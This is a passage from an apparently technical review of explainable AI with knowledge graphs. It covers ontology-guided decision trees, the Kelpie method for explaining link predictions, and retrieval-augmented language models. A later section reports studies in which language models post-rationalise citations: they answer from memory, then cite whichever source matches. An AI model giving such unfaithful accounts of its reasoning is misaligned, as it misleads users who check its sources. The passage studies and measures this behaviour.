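The complexity score combines the number of end points with the number of branches leading to them, using a coefficient from *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). The ontology made the trees only slightly simpler by this score. Trees learned directly from the records scored 5.9 for loans and 5.64 for heart disease, and were no more accurate than the extracted trees.

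The loss of fidelity is tiny for loans and about one percentage point for heart disease. The heart data has so few patients that one point could be a single test case. It is also hard to judge how good 88% fidelity is without knowing how often each network gives its more common answer. If a network approved 80% of applicants, a tree that approved everyone would have 80% fidelity.

### The user study

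Sixty-three volunteers took part online, 34 with the loan trees and 29 with the heart trees. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited them from students, friends and acquaintances. Their average age was 33, 28 of them had PhDs, and 47 already had some familiarity with decision trees. Nobody was told which trees came from the ontology. There were four tasks:

- In classification, participants used a tree to work out the decision for a given person.
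- In inspection, they judged a statement such as that a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.
- In comparison, they saw two trees of the same size, one of each kind, and rated which was easier to understand.
- In empowerment, they named an action, if there was one, that would change a person's outcome.

The first two tasks used all six trees for one domain. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and how easy the tree was to understand. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, so the last column below shows each improvement divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two conditions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

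| Task and measure | Without ontology | With ontology | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct | 87% | 94% | 0.25 |
| Classification: time | 43 s | 24 s | 0.40 |
| Classification: confidence | 4.38 | 4.56 | 0.21 |
| Classification: ease | 4.06 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Inspection: correct | 78% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Inspection: time | 28 s | 21 s | 0.21 |
| Inspection: confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 | 0.29 |
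| Inspection: ease | 3.83 | 4.20 | 0.37 |
| Empowerment: correct | 49% | 67% | 0.37 |
| Empowerment: time | 117 s | 58 s | 0.63 |

Every difference favours the ontology and is statistically significant. Some very slow answers inflate the average times, but people were still faster with the ontology when the researchers analysed the logarithms of the times for correct answers. In classification and inspection, the ontology still helped after the researchers adjusted for the trees' complexity scores. In a more detailed analysis of the empowerment task, accuracy was better only for loans, but people answered faster in both domains.

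In the comparison task, participants again clearly preferred the ontology trees when the trees were small or medium, but for large trees the preference appeared only with loans. *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, covers only the classification and inspection tasks. It gives longer inspection times for the same 63 people (36 and 27 seconds), but the difference is in the same direction.

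The main weakness is that the study used only six pairs of trees, and its statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not for the peculiarities of individual trees. The results from the 63 participants are therefore fairly reliable evidence that these particular ontology trees were easier, but not that others would be.

The study also doesn't show whether generality was the reason. The ontology trees left out some features entirely, which could make them easier to read whatever the remaining features meant. For instance, the small loan tree built with the ontology doesn't use education, so a reader could reject a statement about education at a glance. A useful control would shuffle the ontology's weights among the features and build new trees. If people found those trees just as easy to read, the concepts would not explain the improvement.

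### What a more readable tree costs

Confalonieri and colleagues argue that in many applications the gain in understanding more than makes up for the lost fidelity. A rough calculation supports them if the goal is to predict what the network will decide. Suppose people's reading errors are unrelated to the tree's errors. A reader then predicts the network correctly when both the reader and the tree are right, or when both are wrong and the errors cancel out. For the heart trees, using the classification scores from both domains:

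without the ontology: 0.87 × 0.892 + 0.13 × 0.108 ≈ 79%

with the ontology: 0.94 × 0.882 + 0.06 × 0.118 ≈ 84%

On these figures, fidelity could fall to about 83% before the ontology tree lost its advantage.

However, a tree with high fidelity can still get the network's reasons wrong, and the calculation doesn't cover those reasons. This matters most in the empowerment task, where the researchers asked what would change the outcome according to the tree. An applicant wants advice that would change the decision of the bank's network. The researchers could have tested the tree's advice by making each suggested change to an application and running the network on it.

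### A second study with 234 people

The closest thing to a replication is Llugiqi's master's-level thesis at TU Wien, *Improving decision trees with domain ontologies* (2022). She used seven medical datasets and questionnaires with 234 participants on four diseases. For heart disease and breast cancer, she wrote ontologies by hand and used information content as in the original method. She also extracted ontologies for all seven datasets from SNOMED-CT, a large standard medical terminology.

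Information content did not work with the SNOMED-CT ontologies. The dataset's features had no narrower concepts below them in the hierarchy, so Llugiqi's calculation gave every feature a weight of zero. Counting them as the 2021 paper counts "loan applicant" would also have given them all the same weight, leaving the ranking of questions unchanged. She replaced information content with a relevance score, which favours concepts that have many connections or are close to one that does.

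| | No ontology | Handmade ontology, information content | SNOMED-CT, relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Inspection: correct | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Empowerment: correct | 43% | 40% | 61% |
| Classification: time | 76 s | 38 s | 46 s |
| Inspection: time | 47 s | 32 s | 46 s |
| Empowerment: time | 66 s | 77 s | 71 s |
| Classification: ease | 4.33 | 4.19 | 4.34 |
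| Inspection: ease | 4.14 | 3.94 | 4.11 |

With the original method, people were no more accurate and did not find the trees easier. They were faster at classification and inspection, but the 76-second average has a standard deviation of 334 seconds, so a few people who left the page open could account for much of the gap. Llugiqi concludes that the SNOMED-CT trees were more understandable and produced more correct answers. However, they produced more correct answers only on the empowerment task and slightly fewer on the other two, and their ratings for ease were almost identical to those of the trees without an ontology.

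This is not a conclusive refutation either. The handmade column covers two diseases and the other columns cover four, so the diseases may explain some of the differences. Llugiqi compares the methods' averages without significance tests. Her participants were also younger, averaging 23 years old. Still, if the original method reliably made trees easier to understand, so many participants should have shown some improvement in accuracy or ease.

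The small loss in fidelity did not recur in these tests. With handmade ontologies and information content, fidelity rose from 73% to 90% for heart disease and fell from 75% to 67% for breast cancer. The heart disease percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 patients for the plain tree but 31 for the ontology trees, so the rise may partly reflect different patients. With SNOMED-CT and the relevance score, fidelity fell by ten percentage points for hepatitis and did not change for diabetes or lung cancer.

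All these datasets are tables with named columns, such as age or type of chest pain, that people can match to concepts by hand. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest automating the matching with general knowledge graphs such as DBpedia. For images, they propose linking concepts to the patterns that a network's internal filters detect, because a single pixel doesn't correspond to a concept. A tree built that way would also depend on those links being correct.

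## Explaining predicted facts in a knowledge graph

Trepan Reloaded uses an ontology to describe a network that learned from a table. A model can also learn from a knowledge graph itself and predict facts that are missing from it. Rajabi and Etminani left this task, called link prediction, out of their review of 40 studies. If a graph records that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in the USA, a model may predict the missing triple "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". An explanation identifies the known facts that led to the prediction. Researchers can check it by deleting those facts and retraining the model, which is an unusually direct test of faithfulness. They have done much less to test whether the explanations help people.

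### Scoring a triple with TransE

Most link prediction models use embeddings, so each entity and relation becomes a list of numbers, or vector. TransE, an early and simple model, treats a relation as a step from one point to another:

distance = ‖h + r − t‖

Here h, r and t are the vectors of the subject, the relation and the object, and the bars stand for length. A small distance means a plausible triple. Training adjusts the vectors so that known triples have smaller distances than false ones.

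Suppose we want to know which country the town of Penarth is in. With made-up vectors in two dimensions, Penarth is (2, 3) and "located in" is (3, 1), so their sum is (5, 4).

| Candidate | Vector | Distance from (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | (4, 4) | 1 |
| England | (10, 4) | 5 |
| Brazil | (5, −4) | 8 |

The model returns Wales because it is the closest, but the calculation does not explain why the predicted fact would be true. The coordinates do not correspond to named properties, and the model does not record which facts moved Penarth to (2, 3) during training. LIME or SHAP could score the coordinates, but knowing that the first mattered more than the second would not help a geographer understand the prediction.

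TransE also has trouble when many entities share an answer. If Penarth and Cardiff both had a distance of zero from Wales, they would need identical vectors. Newer models use more complicated formulas. On YAGO3-10, a graph with about a million training facts, TransE ranked the right entity first in 6.6% of tests and the newer ComplEx did so in 49.9%, but neither model gives a reason for its scores.

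### Models with readable steps

One response is to use a different kind of model. In their survey of 55 publications, chosen from 163, Schramm and colleagues separate models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc methods. They use "explainable AI" only for post-hoc methods and "comprehensible AI" for both groups.

In their running example, Klara builds the BMW 3 Series, which BMW produces in Munich, and the model predicts that she works in Munich. An interpretable model might use this rule:

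x builds y, and y is produced in z ⇒ x works in z

The rule makes the prediction, so it is also a faithful explanation. Schramm and colleagues report that rule-mining programs such as AnyBURL now scale to large graphs with state-of-the-art accuracy, so using readable rules may sacrifice little accuracy or scalability.

DeepPath predicts the answer with TransE, then trains a separate program to find an informative path to it. Schramm and colleagues say this path is not a faithful explanation because it plays no part in the prediction. In MINERVA, by contrast, a program starts at Klara and follows links until it stops at an answer, so the path produces the prediction. A person can read this path but not the neural network that chose each step.

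The survey does not apply the distinction consistently. It classifies CrossE as interpretable, although CrossE predicts with embeddings and only then searches for supporting paths. This approach is much closer to DeepPath than to MINERVA.

Schramm and colleagues found few post-hoc methods for link prediction and no established way to compare post-hoc methods on graphs. But many people already use embedding models and cannot simply replace them with rules, so they need a way to connect a trained model's prediction to the facts it learned from.

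### Necessary and sufficient facts

Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, introduced Kelpie for this purpose. It produces two kinds of explanation:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about the subject whose removal from the training data would change the model's answer.
- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about the subject that would produce the same answer for other entities. For example, adding "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping's facts might make the model predict that he is American.

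A necessary explanation often has to contain several facts. Suppose the graph places Penarth in South Wales, Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan, and a made-up fourth fact links it loosely to England. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each fact alone would put the sum of Penarth and "located in" at a different position, in order (4, 5), (3, 4), (5, 3) and (8, 4), and that training puts it at their average.

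| Facts removed | Sum | Distance to Wales | Distance to England | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | 1 | 5 | Wales |
| South Wales | (5.3, 3.7) | 1.4 | 4.7 | Wales |
| South Wales and Glamorgan | (6.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | Wales |
| All three Welsh regions | (8, 4) | 4 | 2 | England |

Removing any one or two of the facts does not change the answer, so the necessary explanation is all three. Rossi and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. The two earlier methods they tested, Data Poisoning and Criage, each return a single fact, and both returned the one about South Wales. Removing it and retraining did not change the prediction. Kelpie returned the facts about all three regions, and removing them changed the prediction.

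Retraining the whole model for every possible explanation would take far too long, so Kelpie narrows the search:

1. It keeps the 20 facts about the subject that lead closest to the predicted answer. For Obama's nationality, "president of the USA" is zero steps from the USA, his birth in Honolulu is one step away, and Bill Gates's support for him is two steps away, through Seattle.
2. It creates two copies of the subject, called mimics, and trains one on all the subject's facts and the other without the facts under test. Everything else in the model stays fixed. The difference in the answer's rank estimates what full retraining would do.
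3. It tests single facts first, then combinations of up to four, starting with those whose facts had the largest average effect individually. It stops when the estimated effect passes a threshold, usually a drop of five places for necessary explanations. If nothing passes, it returns the best set it found.

Twenty facts have 6,195 combinations of one to four, but Kelpie usually tests only dozens or hundreds. An explanation generally takes seconds or minutes.

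Kelpie leaves the finished model unchanged, which makes it a post-model method. But it isn't model-agnostic in the way LIME is, because it has to train new vectors inside the model.

A more serious limitation is that Kelpie uses only facts about one entity. It could return Obama's birth in Honolulu but not the fact that Honolulu is in the USA, so the reader has to supply the second link. For a predicted interaction between fluconazole and warfarin, it could return "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" but not "CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin". A later method, *eXpath* (2025), uses paths as evidence. Its abstract reports explanations about 20% better on two measures, in 61.4% less time than the best existing method.

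### Testing explanations by retraining

To test necessary explanations, Rossi and colleagues took 100 correct predictions for each combination of three models and five datasets. They removed the facts in all 100 explanations, retrained the model from scratch and counted how many predictions it still got right. This tests the mimics too, since full retraining does not use them. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024), which presents another explanation method, also links faithfulness to necessary explanations.

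The table shows how many of the 100 correct answers each model lost. FB15k-237 is a sample of the general-purpose graph Freebase, and ConvE is a neural network.

| Method | ComplEx, YAGO3-10 | TransE, YAGO3-10 | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 96 | 74 | 59 | 43 |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 87 | 64 | 44 | 29 |
| Data Poisoning | 81 | 67 | 34 | 29 |
| Criage | 5 | not tested | 9 | 29 |

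After Kelpie removed at most 400 of the more than one million facts in YAGO3-10, ComplEx lost nearly all of the answers.

Retraining with nothing removed would be a useful control, because training involves chance and some answers might change anyway. Criage's results provide a rough substitute. With ComplEx on YAGO3-10, the model lost only five answers when retrained without the facts Criage selected, so chance probably accounts for few of the 96 it lost without Kelpie's. With ConvE on FB15k-237, the model lost at least 29 answers with every method, so it is harder to tell how many of those losses came from removing the selected facts.

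Kelpie and Data Poisoning did worse on FB15k-237 than on YAGO3-10. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to biases that make some answers easy to predict regardless of the facts about the subject. If a model predicts "USA" for Obama mainly because most people in the data are American, no fact about Obama explains the prediction, and Kelpie cannot report the real reason.

Sufficient explanations were tested by transferring their facts to ten other entities per prediction. On YAGO3-10, this produced the intended answer in 86% of 1,000 cases with ComplEx but only 5% with TransE, perhaps because TransE had learned few useful patterns from that graph.

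In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, Kondylakis reran ten combinations of model, dataset and type of explanation and got similar results. Repeating all the main experiments would have taken more than four months of continuous computing.

Some of Kelpie's explanations exposed poor reasons for correct answers. Models trained on YAGO3-10 predicted several people's birthplaces from their football teams. One predicted that Otto Hemele was born in Prague because of his affiliation with the club Slavia Prague. Adding similar team affiliations to other people's entries changed their predicted birthplaces too, so the explanation describes the model correctly. The graph contains a lot of information about football and little personal information, and players may be slightly more likely to play for a team from their birthplace. A developer who saw these explanations would know to add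 better data.

### A common framework

Kelpie can return four facts where Data Poisoning and Criage return one, which gives it an advantage in a test that counts lost answers. Other methods differ in which facts they search and how researchers evaluate them. For example, *LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) proposed both a new method and a new benchmark. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) argues that these differences make studies hard to compare.

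They define an explanation as a set of facts X that does well on two goals at once:

minimise |X|, the number of facts

maximise Ψ(X), the effect on the prediction

For a necessary explanation, Ψ is the answer's new rank minus its old rank. Suppose removing one fact moves the right answer from 1st place to 16th, and removing two moves it to 31st. The second explanation is more effective but longer, so neither is better overall. One explanation is better overall only if it is at least as good on both effectiveness and length, and better on at least one of them.

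The framework separates what an explanation is from how a program searches for it, which exposes a weakness in Kelpie's sufficient explanations. Strictly, a set of facts is sufficient if a model trained on those facts alone would make the same prediction, but embedding models learn almost nothing from a few triples. Kelpie instead tests whether the facts lead to the same prediction for ten other entities, which is under 0.1% of the entities in FB15k-237. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with three facts that together establish that Paris is a European city: Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Under Kelpie's definition, the explanation would contain only the first fact, and Kelpie would test it by placing Los Angeles in Île-de-France.

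They also criticise a common measure, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank. In their example, two right answers both start in 2nd place, and three methods remove different facts:

| Method | New ranks | MRR | Average drop in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 0.31 | 3 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 0.38 | 1 |

A lower MRR is supposed to mean a better explanation, so B scores better than C even though the total drop is the same. MRR gives more weight to changes near the top of the ranking, while the average drop weights every place equally but is sensitive to outliers. Lonardi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures and always reporting the number of facts.

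They then retested the methods on 50 correct predictions by ComplEx on FB15k-237:

| Method | Average number of facts | Average drop in rank | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 28% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 1 | 0.28 | 22% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Criage | 1 | 0.14 | 4% |

Kelpie had about twice the effect of Data Poisoning but used almost four times as many facts, so neither is better on both measures. The AnyBURL Explainer and Criage had similar average drops, but the AnyBURL Explainer changed seven answers while Criage changed only two, one of which fell a long way.

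Kelpie's 28% is the more worrying figure, because Rossi and colleagues reported 59% for the same model and dataset. Kondylakis had reproduced that part of their work, so a mistake in the original seems unlikely. In the new test, Lonardi and colleagues used a smaller sample and different training settings, and 72% of the answers did not change when they removed facts that were supposed to be necessary. If the settings explain the difference, how well Kelpie works depends on how the model was trained, and a user would need to repeat the test on their own model.

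### Whether the explanations help people

Rossi and colleagues also ran a user study with 44 people, few of them computer scientists, using 36 predictions by ComplEx and TransE. Participants rated the clarity of the explanations at 8.6 out of 10. When asked what would happen after removing or adding the facts, they answered correctly 85% of the time. They rated ComplEx, the more accurate model, as more reliable (7.1) than TransE (5.6).

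This shows that people can understand what the two kinds of explanation mean. It is weaker evidence that explanations are useful, because someone who remembered the definition of "necessary" could answer the question about removal without learning anything about the model. All 36 predictions were also correct, so the study could not test whether explanations help people notice mistakes. The Doctor XAI experiment had the same problem.

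Lonardi and colleagues argue that explanations should answer users' actual questions, such as whether the model would still predict that a chemical reaction produces B if it had not seen that A reacts with C. Necessary explanations suit this question fairly well, but Lonardi and colleagues call for human evaluation and warn that even a good answer describes the model rather than the chemistry.

User studies are slow, so Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, use a language model in place of the user. It tries to complete a triple twice, once without the explanation and once with it:

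score = correct with explanation − correct without explanation

Each term is 1 if the language model gives the same answer as the link prediction model and 0 otherwise. The explanation therefore scores 1 if it changes a different answer to the same one, 0 if it makes no difference to whether the answers match, and −1 if it changes a matching answer to a different one. If the language model already answers that Penarth is in Wales without the explanation, even a perfect explanation of that prediction scores 0.

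According to the abstract, LP-DIXIT's scores agreed overall with users' evaluations, and the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. Retraining tests tend to give higher scores to longer explanations. These results are compatible because a model may rely on three facts about Penarth while a reader needs only one to guess the answer, so a short explanation can be more helpful but less complete. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi nevertheless report in *An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that different ways of evaluating the same methods gave broadly consistent results.

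The same team built a software library, GRainsaCK, to make such comparisons easier. One command trains the models, generates explanations and scores them with LP-DIXIT (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025, *GRAINSACK*). The library includes Criage, Data Poisoning, Kelpie and a successor, Kelpie++, which summarises the graph to reduce the number of candidate facts. It also includes baselines that pick facts at random, a control the original Kelpie tests lacked. The paper demonstrates the software but doesn't rank the methods.

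GRainsaCK can also check the language model's scores against three datasets of reference explanations. Only FR200K has ratings from people. It covers French royal families, with 2,125 entities, six relations and 12,357 triples. Users rated how intuitive each explanation was, and Barile and colleagues divided the ratings into three groups labelled 1, 0 and −1. In LP-DIXIT, however, −1 means that an explanation would make a reader's answer worse, which an unintuitive explanation may not do. The other two datasets are synthetic, and GRainsaCK treats their explanations as good because they follow from the rules that generated the data, so agreement with them is little evidence of how people would respond to the explanations.

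The language model is told to give the object that makes the triple true, not the answer the link prediction model would give. The two are the same when the prediction is correct, and GRainsaCK selects predictions that rank the known answer first. This makes it hard to detect explanations that are persuasive for the wrong reason. "Otto Hemele is affiliated with Slavia Prague" would probably help a language model guess that he was born in Prague, and the explanation would score 1, but the same kind of fact would be just as persuasive for a player born elsewhere. A better test would include wrong predictions, and Kelpie can already search for the facts behind them.

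## At answer time: language models that draw on a knowledge graph

Link prediction models learn the facts in their graph during training, so Kelpie has to train new vectors to estimate which facts a prediction depended on. A language model can receive a few facts from a graph along with each question, so researchers can delete a fact, ask again and compare the answers without any training. The comparison can mislead, though, because the model may have learned the same facts from its training text and be able to answer without the graph.

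### Retrieval as a fourth stage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches an outside source for material relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt, which is the text the model receives. When the source is a knowledge graph, the material is a set of triples or a path. If a pharmacist asks whether a patient on warfarin can take fluconazole, the program might add "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" and "CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin". We can write this as:

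answer = f(question, retrieved facts; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay the same from one question to the next.

This fits poorly into a scheme of before, during and after training. Training has finished by the time the program retrieves the facts, which rules out the first two stages. Post-model methods only explain the finished model, whereas a retrieved fact can turn a "yes" into a "no". It is simpler to add a fourth stage, answer time:

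| When the graph enters | Can it change the model's parameters? | Can it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | yes | yes |
| After training, to explain the model | no | no |
| At answer time | no | yes |

Treating answer time as a separate stage is useful because a hospital can correct a wrong triple in the graph before the next question, while a model that learned the triple in training may need retraining. One could instead treat the language model, the search program and the graph as a single system and call the graph "in-model", since it is part of that system, but the label would obscure this difference.

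Bresso and colleagues' rules also use a knowledge graph at answer time, because they need a new drug's features from the graph to classify it. But training had already established what those features meant for liver injury, whereas a language model may not have been trained on the graph it is given.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) sorts systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph by how they connect the two. Tuning-based systems train the model on material from the graph, retrieval-based systems put facts from the graph in the prompt, and agent-based systems let the model explore the graph step by step. Only the tuning-based systems fit easily into the three-stage scheme (before, during and after training).

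### How KGRAG-Ex finds a path

Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, describe a medical question-answering system that also tests which parts of a path influence its answers. It works as follows:

1. To build the graph, a language model extracts triples from short chunks of medical articles. It labels each entity as a disease, a medication and so on, and the program records which article and chunk each triple came from.
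2. When a question arrives, a language model picks out the entities in it, and the program matches them to the graph.
3. The program finds the shortest path between those entities. If there is none, it falls back on an ordinary text search.
4. The program turns the path into a short paragraph, which helps it find relevant documents and gives the language model context for its answer.

The graph has 53,411 entities and 133,287 links, which Balanos and colleagues extracted from part of StatPearls, a collection of medical articles.

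The shortest path is not always the most relevant one. In the warfarin example, the less important route through CYP3A4 has the same number of links as the one through CYP2C9. Matching entities can also go wrong. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) describes a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, which was supplied with facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

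### Removing and altering parts of the warfarin path

To explain an answer, KGRAG-Ex removes an entity, a link or a whole triple from the path and asks the question again.

Suppose the question is whether adding fluconazole to warfarin mainly raises the risk of bleeding, raises the risk of blood clots, or makes no difference. The table gives answers from three imaginary models. The first uses only the path, the second uses only its memory, and the third uses the path when it is complete and its memory otherwise.

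| Change to the path | Path only | Memory only | Path, then memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | bleeding | bleeding | bleeding |
| Remove CYP2C9 | no difference | bleeding | bleeding |
| Remove the link "inhibits" | no difference | bleeding | bleeding |
| Remove "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" | no difference | bleeding | bleeding |
| Replace "inhibits" with "induces" | clots | bleeding | clots |

A drug that induces an enzyme makes the body produce more of it. Warfarin would then break down faster, and clots would become the main danger.

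The three removals identify the model that uses only the path, but they don't distinguish between the other two. Only altering the path shows that the third model used it for its original answer, because that model gives the same answer when the path is removed. KGRAG-Ex removes parts but does not alter them, and Balanos and colleagues leave reversing links and adding false entities to future work. If an answer stays the same after every removal, the model didn't need the path but may still have used it.

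An answer that changes can also be hard to interpret, as the paper's example shows. An exam question describes a baby born without kidneys. The lack of kidneys left too little fluid in the womb, so the lungs did not develop properly. The question asks whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The right answer is a sequence, because each problem caused the next. KGRAG-Ex retrieved a path through high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs and answered "an association". When the program removed the high blood pressure from the path, the answer changed to "a sequence".

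The system's explanation identifies this condition as the most important one for answering the question. That may be true, but apparently because the condition misled the model. A user who saw only the explanation would have no reason to suspect that the answer was wrong.

Oddly, removing only the link "has risk factor" in the example changed the answer, but removing the whole triple that contained it did not. The model may have reacted to the broken sentence rather than to the missing information. Asking the unchanged question several times would show how often the answer varies by chance.

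### What the removal tests found

Balanos and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions from two datasets: MedMCQA, which is drawn from medical entrance exams, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They do not name the language model that answered the questions, so it is hard to know which current models the results apply to.

| Largest effect | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an entity | 41 | 6 |
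| Removing a link | 30 | 8 |
| Removing a triple | 57 | 23 |
| Total | 128 | 37 |

Removing a triple had the strongest effect, as expected, because it removes the most information. But the counts only break down the cases in which something had an effect. To judge how much the system relies on its paths, we would also need to know how often a removal left the answer unchanged.

Removals near the start of a path changed the answer more often than later ones. Diseases, symptoms and body parts were the most influential kinds of entity, though diseases and symptoms make up almost half of the graph and would appear often in any case. Balanos and colleagues also found that the entities with the most and the fewest links mattered most. This could be an artefact of short paths, because on a path of three entities, two will usually have either the most or the fewest links.

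The clearest benefit is fewer calls to the language model. Explaining an answer took about 20, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes a few words of retrieved text at a time.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, object that KGRAG-Ex had no way to evaluate the quality of its explanations. Their own system also removes entities and links, and scores each part p by how much the answer changes:

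importance of p = 1 − similarity(original answer, answer without p)

It first merges duplicates such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson", because removing only one would leave the information available under the other name. It can also replace a name with a synonym, such as "Coumadin" for "warfarin". If the model's answer depends on the facts, it should stay the same, so a change suggests that the model is sensitive to wording.

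Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on stories and trivia with five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Its explanations had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.54 for RAG-Ex. However, they scored the explanations against a reference that treats the parts of the graph most similar to the answer as the relevant ones. For the answer "bleeding", that would favour an entity called "bleeding" over the enzyme CYP2C9, even if the model had relied on CYP2C9. The score is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased.

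### Whether a cited path is the model's reason

Many systems ask the language model to cite the facts it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped cause the statement. A model might write from memory that fluconazole and warfarin cause bleeding, then look for a triple that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The citation would be correct but not faithful, and a pharmacist who checked it would find nothing wrong.

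They estimated that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, but they used an older model, Command R+, and their test lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, five text passages and had it cite one for every sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

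| Questions | Citations that moved |
|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% |

None of these citations changed without the added words. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan could only have detected a change of about seven percentage points or more, so they may have missed a smaller improvement.

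The percentages do not count every unfaithful citation, because a model that answers from memory may still cite the right passage both times. The experiment also used text rather than triples. It would be hard to repeat exactly with a graph, because adding four words to a triple could turn it into a different fact.

Canedo's experiments used triples from Wikidata, a large public graph. He tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is now its developer's latest. For each of 125 questions, he supplied triples that included the path to the answer, triples from an unrelated question, or no triples. The scores are F1, where 1 means a perfect match with the expected answer.

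| Triples in the prompt | Told to use only the supplied facts | Allowed to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| With the right path | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When the models could use their own knowledge but were given the wrong triples, they scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. A removal test on a question the model can already answer would therefore often show no effect.

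The first column is more encouraging. If the models had ignored the instruction and answered from memory, they should have scored well above 0.005 with the wrong triples, so the instruction evidently suppressed most of those answers. This does not show that the models relied on the path when it was present and agreed with what they knew.

The path itself clearly matters on average. When Canedo kept it but replaced all the surrounding triples with irrelevant ones, F1 changed by only 0.003 in the four models he tested this way. He also reports that about 90% of the triples the models cited were "faithful", meaning only that they appeared in the prompt.

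Altering facts gives stronger evidence that a model's answers depend on the graph. Canedo cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which adding misleading triples cut the F1 score of RoG, a system that retrieves graph paths, from 70% to 38%, so its answers must have depended on the triples to some extent.

### Known and unknown facts

Researchers can also use facts that no model could have learned. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, compared real medical facts with invented ones on four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. On medical exam questions, adding facts from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs and diseases, changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. On questions about fictional drugs and diseases, accuracy rose from about 22%, roughly what guessing would give, to between 99% and 100%.

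A third test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones. All four models got every textbook fact right without the graph. For the invented facts, they scored between 22% and 33% without the graph and 100% with it.

Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database they used. It sells private databases, so it benefits from such a strong result on invented facts. But the finding that public graphs add nothing does not help the company, and both results agree with Canedo's.

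Language models can sometimes work out new facts without a knowledge graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs approved in 2026, and the models identified about 84% of the uses without the graph, often from clues in the names. Invented names are therefore safer for testing whether a model uses its graph.

A large language model probably learned about the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin in training, so a citation of the CYP2C9 path is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. But a hospital's private record that a certain patient bled on this combination could hardly have been in the training data, so a correct answer about that patient very likely came from the retrieved fact.

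### Making the path produce the answer

A system can avoid some of this uncertainty by taking its answer directly from the graph. In a third arm of their mixed test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used a fixed program, with no language model, that looked up the relevant triple and matched it to one of the options. It answered every question correctly. The program's explanation is faithful for the same reason a rule's is, but the program works only for questions that someone has written it to handle.

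In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) let small language models choose the path through a knowledge graph. At each step, the model sees the available links, picks one and decides whether to stop. The entity where it stops is the answer, so the path produces the answer, as in MINERVA. With one worked example in the prompt, Ministral 3 8B reached a correct answer on 89% of 1,504 questions.

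The researchers then tried a common alternative in which the model searches the graph and afterwards writes an answer in its own words:

| Model | Path ended at a right answer | Written answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29% | 41% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 30% | 48% |
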